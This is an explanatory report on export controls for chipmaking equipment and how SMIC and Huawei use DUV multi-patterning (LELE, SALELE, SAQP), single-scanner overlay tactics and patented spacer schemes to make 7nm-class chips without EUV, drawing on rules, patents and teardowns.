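# How far process workarounds undermine export controls on chipmaking equipment

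## What do the controls on chipmaking equipment restrict, and what did they leave available?

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to get a government licence before they sell certain machines, parts, software or services abroad. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used these controls to keep the most advanced machines out of China. The US government says it restricts them because the chips they make are used in weapons design, military artificial intelligence and surveillance. The most important machine is the lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a coated silicon wafer. The best scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and their only commercial supplier, the Dutch company ASML, is not allowed to sell them to China.

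Chinese chipmakers, above all SMIC, the country's largest contract manufacturer, and its customer Huawei, have responded to the controls with process workarounds. These are changes in how a manufacturer patterns, lays out or stacks chips that give finer or denser circuits without the restricted machine. Whether a workaround undermines a control depends partly on what the control covered, and several rules still allowed the sale of capable machines.

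### Making a chip, layer by layer

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. A machine first coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that reacts to light. A scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the master pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath, and a deposition machine lays down the next film of metal or insulator. Dozens of these cycles produce the transistors and the wiring above them. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. A speck of dust or a misplaced line can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is the yield.

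How much circuitry fits on a die depends largely on pitch, the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next. Engineers also quote the half-pitch, which for evenly spaced lines is the width of a single line. Manufacturers give each process generation a node name such as "14nm" or "7nm", but the name no longer corresponds to any particular length on the chip. Overlay is how accurately one exposure lines up with the patterns already on the wafer. Advanced fabs have to keep the error within a few nanometres, because a misaligned layer may connect to the wrong wire or to none.

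The finest line that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. K reflects how hard the fab pushes the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. Dry deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners have air between the lens and the wafer. Most use light of 248 nanometres, but the most advanced use 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of about 0.93, which gives them a limit near 52 nanometres. DUV immersion scanners use the same 193-nanometre light but put a thin film of water under the lens, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. In *Litho World & Commerce*, a chip-industry veteran who wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk under the name Graphien gives 0.27 as the smallest workable K,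 which makes the practical limit a half-pitch of 38 nanometres, or a pitch of 76. EUV scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the formula gives them a limit near 10 nanometres.

To get a pitch below 76 nanometres from an immersion scanner, a fab has to build the layer from several exposures or extra processing steps. This is called multi-patterning, which the next section explains. It makes overlay critical because the lines of a second exposure have to land in the gaps between the lines of the first.

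### The controls in order, 2019 to 2026

The first control covered only EUV scanners. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government held back the licence that ASML needed to ship one to SMIC. According to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report on a broker's website, the Dutch have never allowed ASML's best EUV machines to go to Chinese customers. American officials, in Graphien's reconstruction, assumed that 7nm production at scale would need EUV. But TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, had already shown before the control took hold that 7nm was possible without EUV. It was making its first 7nm chips on immersion scanners, with three or four passes for a handful of critical layers.

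In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to ship it goods under American jurisdiction. The department would presume denial for items needed only for processes of 10nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. SMIC could therefore go on buying much of what its older processes needed.

The American rule of October 2022 went beyond named companies and described the chips themselves. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau, which is the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if the seller knew that the item would serve a Chinese fab making one of the following:

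- logic chips (processors and the like) with non-planar transistors, whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, or logic chips at a node of 16/14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores files, with 128 or more layers of cells.

Sellers of chipmaking equipment also needed a licence if they did not know what the fab made. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial, except for fabs in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or in a listed group of friendly countries. The same rule forbade "U.S. persons" to ship or service even wholly foreign equipment for the fabs it covered without a licence. It also applied to parts for Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chipmaking machines. Finally, it added a list entry for specified machines,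 mainly for depositing metal, which the bureau expected to bring only about fifty extra licence applications a year.

US allies followed in 2023. In July, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China. The Netherlands announced its rule in June and from September required a licence to export ASML's immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i upward. Less advanced models, including the widely used NXT:1980Di, still needed no Dutch licence.

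American officials closed that gap in October 2023. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covers any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, including EUV scanners. It also covers scanners at 193 nanometres or longer if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and have an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less, a range the rule splits into two bands at 1.50 nanometres.

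American law normally applies to a foreign-made product only if its American content exceeds a set share, known as the *de minimis* level. For scanners in the 1.50-to-2.4 band that are destined for making advanced chips, the bureau set that level at zero, so a single American part was enough to bring an ASML machine under American law. It exempted machines from any country that has put the same equipment on its own control list.

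XM reports that members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and that ASML had to deal with two licensing regimes at once. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced its own licence requirement for the two machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and NL Times reported that it would apply from the next day. ASML (2024) explained that, because of the American exemption, it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for these licences. AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* reports that the Dutch foreign ministry then clarified that ASML also needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for controlled machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. This is important because the controls do not require Chinese fabs to give up scanners they already have.

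In December 2024 the United States widened its controls again, adding 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tools and 140 Entity List entries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It extended American jurisdiction over goods made abroad through two new foreign direct product rules, one of which applies to advanced chipmaking equipment. Under such a rule, a foreign-made item falls under American law if the item, or the plant that made it, was produced with American technology or software (Faegre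 Drinker, 2024).

Changes to the equipment controls since then have been smaller. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection tools to its list from April 2025. On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule chiefly about access to computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, along with tighter controls on contract chipmakers and packaging firms.

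The table sets out how the scanner rules stood for a Chinese buyer after September 2024.

| Scanner | Light | Single-machine overlay | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | any | no sales to China |
| ASML NXT:2000i and later | 193 nm, through water | 1.50 nm or less | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| ASML NXT:1970i and 1980i | 193 nm, through water | above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | Dutch licence since September 2024 |
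| Older immersion, such as the NXT:1965Ci | 193 nm, through water | above 2.4 nm (on Graphien's reading) | outside the American overlay bands |
| Dry DUV | 193 nm or longer, through air | any | outside, because the half-pitch limit is above 45 nm |

A licence requirement is weaker than a ban because the Bureau of Industry and Security can still approve sales. For the newly listed equipment, it judges applications case by case when its end-use rules would not themselves require a licence, as with a fab that makes only older chips. The bureau also applies its rules to each "facility", meaning a building, because one site may hold several production lines at different nodes. A company can therefore be denied equipment for one building but allowed to buy it for another.

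One commenter told the bureau that a Chinese foundry might buy equipment and resell a whole production line to a maker of military goods. The bureau conceded that transfers inside China were a concern, but answered that they already need authorisation and that equipment makers usually have staff on site. The second safeguard is weaker where a fab runs its machines without the suppliers' staff.

### Why critics say overlay was the wrong yardstick

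The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the overlay figure in the American rule as how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern to one that the same scanner printed earlier. It calls this "dedicated chuck overlay", after the chuck, the stage that holds the wafer, though it is also known as single-machine overlay. The bureau's technical argument for using this measure is sound, though limited. Better overlay reduces the error in where the edges of features fall, and finer chips leave less room for such error.

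However, Graphien argues that fabs do not normally tie a wafer to one scanner. In volume production a wafer may pass through any scanner in a matched set, because a line that depends on one machine stops when that machine stops. This flexibility nearly doubles the overlay error. When officials set the Dutch limit at 1.5 nanometres, the machines just above it did look too inaccurate for 7nm if fabs ran them in matched sets.

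A fab can avoid the extra overlay error of a matched set by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for its few most critical layers. A scanner whose own overlay is 1.6 nanometres, just on the permitted side of the 2023 Dutch threshold, would have an error approaching 3 nanometres in a matched set. Used this way, its error stays at 1.6, which is better than a restricted scanner rated at 1.4 nanometres achieves in a matched set. The drawback is the risk of a breakdown. Graphien thinks officials overrated this risk, since ASML's immersion scanners run more than 97% of the time and the company sends engineers within hours when one fails.

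Other methods improve overlay further. The scanner can run more slowly and take more alignment measurements before each exposure. The fab can also measure the pattern in the photoresist before etching makes it permanent, and if the error is too large, strip the resist and print the layer again with corrections. These methods all take machine time, so every leading chipmaker uses them sparingly. If 30% of exposures need rework, the fab needs 30% more scanners for the same output. Graphien thinks a fab can get past the limit if it will pay for more scanners and measuring tools, and that some newer processes use self-aligned steps that make tight overlay unnecessary.

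There was already evidence for this argument when Graphien made it in autumn 2023. Huawei had just released a phone whose processor SMIC had made in a 7nm-class process, and Chinese fabs had been free to buy the NXT:1980Di. ASML advertised that the machine "addresses multiple patterning requirements", according to a product brief quoted in Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. The Huawei chip establishes that SMIC's equipment was good enough for a 7nm-class process, but not which scanner SMIC used or whether it kept wafers on one machine. Graphien offers no data from inside a Chinese fab.

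His second complaint concerns resolution. Before October 2023 the American control list also set its limit at 45 nanometres, but it calculated resolution with a K of 0.35. This gave an immersion scanner a resolution of 50 nanometres, which put it outside the rule, although it can actually print at 38. The Dutch rule of June 2023 and the American revision both changed K to 0.25. Graphien concluded that every immersion scanner ever sold now broke the resolution limit, and that strict enforcement would force YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, to use a smaller aperture and fall about 20% behind its rivals in capacity. He seems to have misread the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's entry applies only to scanners that meet both the resolution condition and one of the overlay bands, so an immersion scanner with an overlay above 2.4 nanometres remains outside it whatever its resolution.

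He was less critical of the 2.4-nanometre limit, which roughly matches the point at which matched sets failed at 7nm. He judged that the October 2023 rules would probably block 7nm and 10nm logic and 18-nanometre DRAM for a fab that had to rely on the machines still permitted. He did not expect them to stop 14nm logic, which needs only double patterning. He also foresaw that ASML might keep shipping the 1980Di with software that held its overlay above the limit, and a later owner could have that restriction lifted. By September 2024 the limit's effectiveness mattered less for new purchases, because the Dutch licence requirement covered ASML's whole immersion range, as Wccftech notes. It still matters for the 1980-series machines that Chinese fabs had already bought.

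### Etching, deposition and inspection

Multi-patterning replaces one exposure with additional etching and deposition, so controls on etching and deposition machines directly affect this workaround. The October 2023 rule removed the 2022 list entry and moved its contents, with many additions, into older entries that other countries' control lists share. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the added machines are used, with limited exceptions, only to make logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nanometres and below.

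In etching, the rule covers machines that remove material with near-atomic precision, including those that cut sideways under a structure. Gate-all-around transistors, the generation after fin transistors, require this sideways cutting. In 2015 the United States lifted an earlier control on directional plasma etching equipment because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral export control agreement, were selling it. The bureau justified the new control by saying that only member states supply the more precise machines.

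The rules list many specific deposition machines but do not cover deposition equipment in general. The listed machines include those for filling contacts and wires with cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium, for building films a fraction of an atomic layer at a time, and for depositing the carbon hard masks that protect a pattern during etching. The bureau dropped one item from the 2022 list, a machine for coating metal with a thin cobalt layer, after a commenter pointed out that fabs had used such machines on 65nm chips for more than a decade. For inspection equipment, the October 2023 rule covered only machines that check masks for EUV lithography, which are of little use to a fab without EUV scanners.

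The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately kept the controls narrow, in what it called "a scalpel approach", to leave trade in older chips alone. As a result, a fab can use a good deal of general-purpose etching and deposition equipment to make finer patterns than its suppliers intended, so long as the building that houses the equipment is supposed to make older chips. The bureau's end-use rule requires a licence if the seller knows that the fab makes advanced chips or, for chipmaking equipment, if the seller does not know what the fab makes. General-purpose machines are exempt from this rule only if the seller has grounds to believe that the building makes only older chips, and that belief may turn out to be wrong.

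### Three tests of a workaround

People on both sides of this debate often argue about different claims because "China can make 7nm chips" may mean several things. Three tests distinguish these meanings.

Whether a chip can be made at all depends on physics and skill, and one working die is enough to show that it can. TSMC had made 7nm chips without EUV before the controls began, so a Chinese 7nm chip, taken alone, is weak evidence that the controls failed.

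The cost of each working chip is the price of processing a wafer divided by the number of working dies on it. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 dies. At a yield of 90%, the fab gets 54 working chips for about $185 each. At 30%, it gets 18 for about $556 each. Multi-patterning raises the cost per working chip because every extra step adds to the price of processing the wafer and creates another chance for a defect. A state that wants the chips badly enough can cover the extra cost.

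The number of chips a fab can make in a month is the number of wafers it can process, times the dies on each, times the yield. Scanner time limits the number of wafers. A layer that needs three exposures takes roughly three times as much scanner time as a layer that needs one, and keeping wafers on a single machine or reworking them adds more. Subsidies help less with output than with cost, because raising output requires buying more scanners, and the licence requirements apply to those purchases.

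## How can an older scanner print lines finer than it can resolve?

An immersion scanner cannot print lines at a pitch much below 80 nanometres in one exposure, yet SMIC ships chips whose finest lines have a pitch of about 32 nanometres. The limit applies only to lines printed in the same exposure, so a fab can add lines between the first ones, either with a second exposure or by depositing thin films along their sides.

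### Why one exposure stops near 80 nanometres

The resolution formula, half-pitch = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, follows from what a mask does to light. Closely spaced lines on a mask act as a diffraction grating. They split the light into several beams, and the beams spread further apart as the pitch shrinks. The lens has to collect at least two of these beams, because the image of the lines comes from the interference between them, and a single beam would light the wafer evenly. The best arrangement sends light through the mask at a slant, so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and the next beam enters at the opposite edge. The lens can then accept beams separated by up to twice its numerical aperture, which gives:

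smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

Half of this pitch is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, which is where the floor of 0.25 for K comes from.

Fabs do not work at that floor, because the image loses contrast and a slight error in focus or exposure ruins the pattern. According to MKS's *Deep UV Photolithography*, a guide from an equipment supplier, K values below 0.3 are too difficult or expensive for common use. Leading fabs go a little lower. At a K of 0.28, an immersion scanner prints a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40 nanometres, which is a pitch of 80 nanometres.

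Cadence, which makes chip-design software, also gives 80 nanometres as the limit. So do SMIC's engineers in a patent application, *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures* (2026), although they mention 76 for the tightest case, as Graphien does. ASML had reached 76 by 2008. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) describes a new immersion scanner, the XT:1950i, with a resolution of 38 nanometres, which corresponds to a pitch of 76. Later immersion machines are faster and align layers more accurately, but their resolution is the same.

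A fab can make a single line narrower than the half-pitch by adjusting the exposure, or by etching the sides of the printed line until it is thin enough. At a pitch of 80 nanometres, for example, it can make lines 20 nanometres wide with 60 nanometres of empty space between them.

### A second exposure

The simplest way to fill that space is to expose the layer twice, a method called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). The fab prints every second line at a pitch of 80 nanometres and etches the pattern into a hard mask under the resist. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, shifts the second pattern by 40 nanometres, and exposes and etches again. The hard mask now holds both sets of lines at half the original pitch.

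LELE does not reach a pitch of 40 nanometres in practice because overlay errors shift the second set of lines relative to the first. Suppose the wires and the gaps between them are each meant to be 20 nanometres wide. If the second exposure is 3 nanometres off, roughly the error of a matched set of scanners near the Dutch threshold, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres. The insulation in the narrow gaps breaks down sooner. Cadence puts the practical limit of LELE at a pitch of about 50 nanometres.

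Self-aligned LELE, or SALELE, removes most of this problem. After the first exposure, the fab deposits a thin film, called a spacer, on the sidewalls of the pattern to separate the first set of lines from the second. SMIC's engineers explain in their application that the spacer's thickness sets the gap between neighbouring wires, so an overlay error no longer changes it. Fabs usually make spacers by atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one atomic layer at a time and gives a very even thickness. The application gives 38 to 40 nanometres as the smallest pitch for SALELE on an immersion scanner. Siemens' *Choosing a SAMP process at 5nm and below* (2019) explains that designers also keep control over the widths and positions of the wires, because the scanner prints both sets directly.

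### Spacers as lines

In self-aligned double patterning (SADP), the spacers themselves define the pattern, and the fab needs only one exposure to make the lines:

1. The fab prints a set of evenly spaced bars and etches them into a sacrificial layer. These bars are the mandrels, or cores.
2. It deposits a film of even thickness over the tops and sides of the mandrels and over the floor between them.
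3. It etches straight down. This removes the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it on the sides, as spacers.
4. It dissolves the mandrels with a chemical that does not attack the spacers. Two spacers now stand where each mandrel stood.
5. It etches the layer underneath, with the spacers as the mask.

Each mandrel leaves two lines, so a pitch of 80 nanometres becomes 40. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process. The fab etches the spacer pattern into a second sacrificial layer, and the resulting lines serve as new mandrels. It then deposits a second film, etches it back and removes the new mandrels, leaving four lines for each original mandrel.

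A little algebra gives the positions of the four lines. Let P be the pitch of the first mandrels, M their width, A the thickness of the first spacer and B that of the second. Every final line has width B, and the gaps between the lines repeat in this order:

A, then M − 2B, then A, then P − M − 2A − 2B

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) starts with printed lines of width M and pitch P. Spacers of thickness A are formed on the sides of those lines, and then spacers of thickness B on the sides of the first spacers. The second spacers define the final lines. The gaps between them are equal when M = A + 2B and P = 4 × (A + B), so the final pitch is a quarter of P. If the first exposure prints at its tightest pitch of 76 nanometres, SAQP can reach a pitch of 19 nanometres.

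| Scheme | How the fab makes the extra lines | Smallest pitch with an immersion scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | no extra lines | 76 to 80 nm |
| LELE | second exposure | about 50 nm |
| SALELE | second exposure, with a spacer between the two sets | 38 to 40 nm |
| SADP | one round of spacers | 38 to 40 nm |
| SAQP | two rounds of spacers | 19 to 20 nm |

### A measured case: the fins in SMIC's N+3 process

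The best public evidence that SMIC uses SAQP comes from a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC made in N+3, its third 7nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut thin slices through the chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis and measured its transistor fins under an electron microscope.

Mandrels, the temporary lines used to position the fins, are removed during manufacturing, so Ahmad and Wagner inferred their spacing from the fins in the finished chip. In the processor cores, the fins stand in pairs about 32 nanometres apart, and the distance to the next pair alternates between 78 and 88 nanometres. Double patterning could produce this if the mandrels were alternately 110 and 120 nanometres apart, but they considered that arrangement unusual. A block of memory on the same chip has a more complex fin pattern.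 They concluded that a single mandrel pitch of 128 nanometres could account for both patterns if followed by self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), which divides the pitch by four to give 32 nanometres.

SMIC has not published its film thicknesses, so suppose that the second spacer is 8 nanometres thick. By the formula above, the first spacer then has to be 24 nanometres thick and the mandrel 40 nanometres wide. The final lines are 8 nanometres wide with 24-nanometre gaps, but the scanner never has to print anything finer than a 128-nanometre pitch, which it can do easily. The fab then removes the fins it does not need.

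This reconstruction is plausible but not certain. Removing fins from a perfectly even 32-nanometre grid would leave 64 or 96 nanometres between the pairs, but the measured distances are 78 and 88 nanometres. SMIC may have shifted the lines on purpose, or the grid may be less regular than the reconstruction implies.

Small errors in the mandrels or the films also make the grid uneven. If the mandrel in this example comes out 42 nanometres wide instead of 40, the distances between neighbouring lines become 34, 32, 30 and 32. Engineers call this pitch walk. It disturbs the next etching step, because material etches at different rates in wide and narrow gaps. When the Belgian research centre imec studied SAQP for fins at pitches of 18 to 24 nanometres, it wanted lines 7 nanometres wide that varied by no more than half a nanometre, according to Semiconductor Digest. A fab that relies on SAQP therefore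 needs excellent deposition and etching as well as a good scanner.

### Overlay, cuts and edge placement error

Self-aligned steps avoid overlay error between neighbouring lines because all the lines come from one exposure. If the whole mandrel pattern lands 3 nanometres to the left, every line shifts by the same amount and the gaps stay the same. Like any layer, this one still has to line up with the layers above and below it.

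Spacers form along every side of a mandrel, so they produce long closed loops, but a circuit also needs short, separate segments. The fab makes these segments with cut masks, which remove parts of lines, or block masks, which stop the etch in certain places so that no wire forms there. These extra patterns come from ordinary exposures, so the scanner has to place them accurately on lines that already exist.

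The key measure is edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge falls and where the design put it. Overlay, errors in the size of the cut, rough edges and pitch walk all contribute to it. A cut has to remove the full width of one line without touching its neighbours. If the lines are 16 nanometres wide at a pitch of 32, a 32-nanometre cut that lands perfectly has each edge in the middle of a gap, 8 nanometres from the line on either side. All the errors together have to fit within those 8 nanometres. At a pitch of 24, the margin shrinks to 6.

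Fabs can widen this margin with self-aligned blocks. They make neighbouring lines from different materials, then use an etch that removes only one of the two. A cut can then overlap the lines next to its target without damaging them. In the same example, the fab could widen the cut to 64 nanometres, which would let each edge be off by 24 nanometres instead of 8. According to SemiWiki, the method tolerates overlay and edge placement errors better than a single cut exposure, but it needs two masks because each material needs its own etch.

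Chipmakers with EUV scanners use these methods too. Briggs and Pcethala (2018), in *Self-aligned blocking integration demonstration for critical sub-30 nm pitch Mx level patterning*, combined EUV with double patterning and self-aligned blocks to make wires at a pitch below 30 nanometres. They had first developed the process at a 40-nanometre pitch with an immersion scanner. Siemens' *Comparing multi-patterning at 5nm*, written with imec, describes self-aligned methods as necessary for advanced chips whatever light the scanner uses. Multi-patterning in a Chinese chip is therefore not unusual, but SMIC has to use it on more layers, and with more steps per layer, than chipmakers with EUV.

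This affects how much the export controls can rely on overlay thresholds. Graphien argues that self-aligned steps make tight overlay unnecessary, which is true for the spacing of the lines but only partly true for the cuts. Self-aligned blocks make the cuts more tolerant of overlay error but require extra masks, and a scanner with poor overlay still limits how close together the cuts can be.

### Why SAQP forces regular layouts

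SAQP suits fins better than wires. According to *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures*, the method is easy to use for fins because their pitch is mostly fixed and regular within each area of a chip. Wires vary much more because designers want wide wires for power, narrow ones for signals, and extra space between wires that would otherwise interfere with each other.

The spacers mark where material stays when they are used to make fins, but for wires they commonly mark the insulation, and the metal fills the gaps between them, as *Comparison between multi-colored LEn SADP/SAQP and selective-etching SADP/SAQP* explains. The wire widths are then the four gaps in the formula above: A, M − 2B, A, and P − M − 2A − 2B.

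Two of the four wire widths depend only on A, the thickness of the first film, which is the same across the whole wafer, so a designer cannot widen one of those wires without widening them all. The other two widths depend on M and P, which the mask controls. In any row, every second wire therefore has a fixed width, and the insulation between wires always has the thickness B.

Designers build logic from small blocks of transistors called standard cells, which need wide power lines at their edges. These lines can only go in positions where the mask controls the width, so the number of signal wires between them has to be odd. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, gives the example of five signal wires between two power lines of double width. This cell is 6.5 wire pitches high, or 156 nanometres at a pitch of 24 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 has five signal wires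 between its power lines, and the power lines are 55 nanometres wide, more than twice the width of the other wires.

The application lists two other problems with SAQP. Its wires are hard to match to the usual wiring of on-chip memory (SRAM). It also tends to fill an area with wires packed as densely as possible, including some that no circuit needs. These extra wires add capacitance, which slows signals and wastes power, and removing them normally takes another mask.

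### The Chinese patent filings

Chinese companies have filed several patents on quadruple patterning, and most of those on record are meant to ease these restrictions. They became widely known in March 2024, when TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report on filings by Huawei and SiCarrier, a state-backed chip equipment maker that works with Huawei. China's patent office had just released Huawei's application, which involves SAQP. Huawei wrote in it that the method would give designers more freedom over circuit patterns.

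SiCarrier filed its patent in September 2021 and received the grant in late 2023, according to Asia Times' *China to make 5nm chips with SAQP process* (2024). In the filing, SiCarrier claimed that its method uses DUV machines to reach some of the technical thresholds of 5nm chips and lowers manufacturing cost by avoiding EUV. Asia Times adds that Naura, China's best-known maker of etching equipment, was involved in the project at the time and started its own SAQP research in March 2024.

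SiCarrier's method, which news reports usually call SAQP, differs from the classical version. chentfred describes the steps in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*. The fab forms first spacers on the mandrels and removes the mandrels, as usual. It then uses a second mask to cut the first spacers before it deposits the second film. It covers the cut spacers with that film and fills the remaining trenches with another material. A third mask marks where in this filling the final etch should leave no line. The first spacers and the filling together give four lines for every mandrel, separated by the second film. Because the fab cuts the two kinds of line at different steps, a cut in one kind does not damage the other.

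chentfred calculates that three masks could be enough for a layer with a wire pitch of 28 nanometres, which is about what a 5nm-class process needs, if all the cuts fall on a diagonal grid. The example is chentfred's own and does not come from SiCarrier. It also depends on design rules that keep line ends well apart, so the method needs few masks only when designers accept a more restricted layout.

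SMIC took a different approach in *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures*. The company first filed the application in China in October 2024, and the American version appeared in April 2026. It divides the chip into two kinds of zone. Processor logic, which needs the greatest density, gets SAQP at a pitch of 24 to 38 nanometres. Memory and input-output circuits get SALELE at 38 nanometres or more. (chentfred calls the second scheme LELE.) The main steps are:

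1. In the dense zones, the fab makes first mandrels and first spacers and then removes the mandrels. The second sacrificial layer underneath remains whole.
2. In the looser zones, it prints a pattern directly. It then etches both patterns into the second sacrificial layer at once.
3. It uses another mask to expose selected parts of that layer and fires ions such as boron or phosphorus into them. The treated parts now resist the chemical that will later remove the rest.
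4. It deposits the second spacers everywhere and dissolves the untreated parts.
5. It etches the pattern into the insulation, with the spacers and the treated parts as the mask, and fills the trenches with metal.

The ion treatment in step 3 can also keep unwanted wires from forming in the dense zones, so the fab doesn't need an extra mask to remove them. The application includes a way to narrow the gap between the ends of two wires. If the cut between them is short enough, the second spacer film on both sides of the cut meets in the middle and fills it.

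By chentfred's count, the whole flow needs up to five masks, the same number as SAQP alone with its cuts and blocks, so its advantage is flexibility. The smallest pitch is in the same class as those of 3nm and 2nm processes, but chentfred expects the chip to have fewer transistors per square millimetre than those processes achieve because of its looser zones.

*Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* (2026), a closely related application that appeared on the same day, deals with the rule about odd numbers of wires. It uses mandrels of two widths, two narrow ones followed by a wide one. The narrow mandrels stand so close together that the first spacers between them merge into one thick spacer. The merged spacer leaves a wide wire in a position that would otherwise have the fixed width, so four narrow wires fit between two wide ones, which allows a shorter cell than five would.

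*Semiconductor Structure Formation Method and Mask* (Jin, 2022), an earlier SMIC application, already described doping part of a mandrel layer with ions so that it resists etching.

### What a patent can and cannot establish

A patent application has to describe a method well enough for a skilled engineer to repeat it, but it does not have to show that the method works on thousands of wafers or report how many working chips it yields. Companies also file patents to block rivals or to keep the option of using a method later, and they draw the claims as broadly as they can. SMIC's range of 24 to 38 nanometres shows what it wants to protect but does not establish what it has made.

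Press coverage has sometimes gone well beyond the filings. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* inferred from a Huawei filing that the company was preparing a 3nm-class process. Commenters pointed out that the filing was several years old and did not mention 3nm or any other node. The inference seems to rest on SAQP's ability, in principle, to reach the 21-to-24-nanometre metal pitches of such a process. But a fab also has to cut the lines and connect them to the layers above, both with acceptable yield. The same article notes that Intel's first 10nm process failed partly because of SAQP, even though Intel had long experience and free access to equipment.

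The filings are better evidence of intent and timing. SiCarrier was working on quadruple patterning by September 2021, a year before the broad American rule of October 2022, so its research was not a response to that rule. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Bloomberg in 2024 that quadruple patterning was good enough for China to make 5nm chips, though it would still need EUV in the long run. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) still described Huawei's patents only as a sign that the company was trying the method.

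The chips themselves are stronger evidence of what SMIC uses in production. In N+3 chips, Ahmad and Wagner found the fin pattern described above and a lowest wiring layer with a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which is too fine for one round of spacers. Both are consistent with SAQP. But a cross-section cannot identify the exact recipe, so it remains unknown whether SMIC used SiCarrier's sequence, one of its own or the classical one.

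## What has SMIC made without EUV, and how does it compare?

Three generations of SMIC's 7nm-class chips have reached the market since 2022, all made without an EUV scanner. SMIC says little about these processes, so outsiders know them mainly through teardowns, in which a laboratory takes the chip out of a finished product and measures it. The newest process, N+3, packs transistors slightly more tightly than TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that uses EUV on several layers, but less tightly than the 5nm process TSMC used to make Huawei's flagship phone processor in 2020.

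### From a bitcoin miner to a flagship phone

In July 2022 TechInsights found that the MinerVa7, a bitcoin-mining machine, used a chip made with N+1, SMIC's first 7nm-class process. A mining chip suits a new process because it repeats one calculation in many identical small blocks and needs very little memory. A phone processor is harder to make because it combines many kinds of circuit and needs large areas of SRAM, on-chip memory whose cells are among the most tightly packed structures on a chip. So when TechInsights began analyzing Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in September 2023, it said that a SMIC 7nm chip with built-in SRAM would be a milestone.

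The phone contained a chip made by SMIC, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights measured the spacing of its gates, fins and lowest wires, and found the features finer than in SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than in the 5nm chips it had examined. It identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second 7nm-class generation. The die covered 107 square millimetres, against 105 for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm before American rules ended that business in late 2020. The Kirin 9000's process was denser, however, so the similar die sizes do not mean the two chips had similar numbers of transistors.

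TSMC made 7nm chips without EUV before SMIC did. Intel did too, though with longer production times and probably lower yields, according to James's TechInsights commentary *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*.

Huawei then stayed on N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* reported Bloomberg's view that the company was unlikely to reach 5nm before 2026. The Mate 80 phones arrived in November 2025 with the Kirin 9030, which observers guessed was a 5nm, 6nm or improved N+2 chip. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as an N+3 chip, and the firm described N+3 as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology. The Express Tribune notes that in October China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign organisations.

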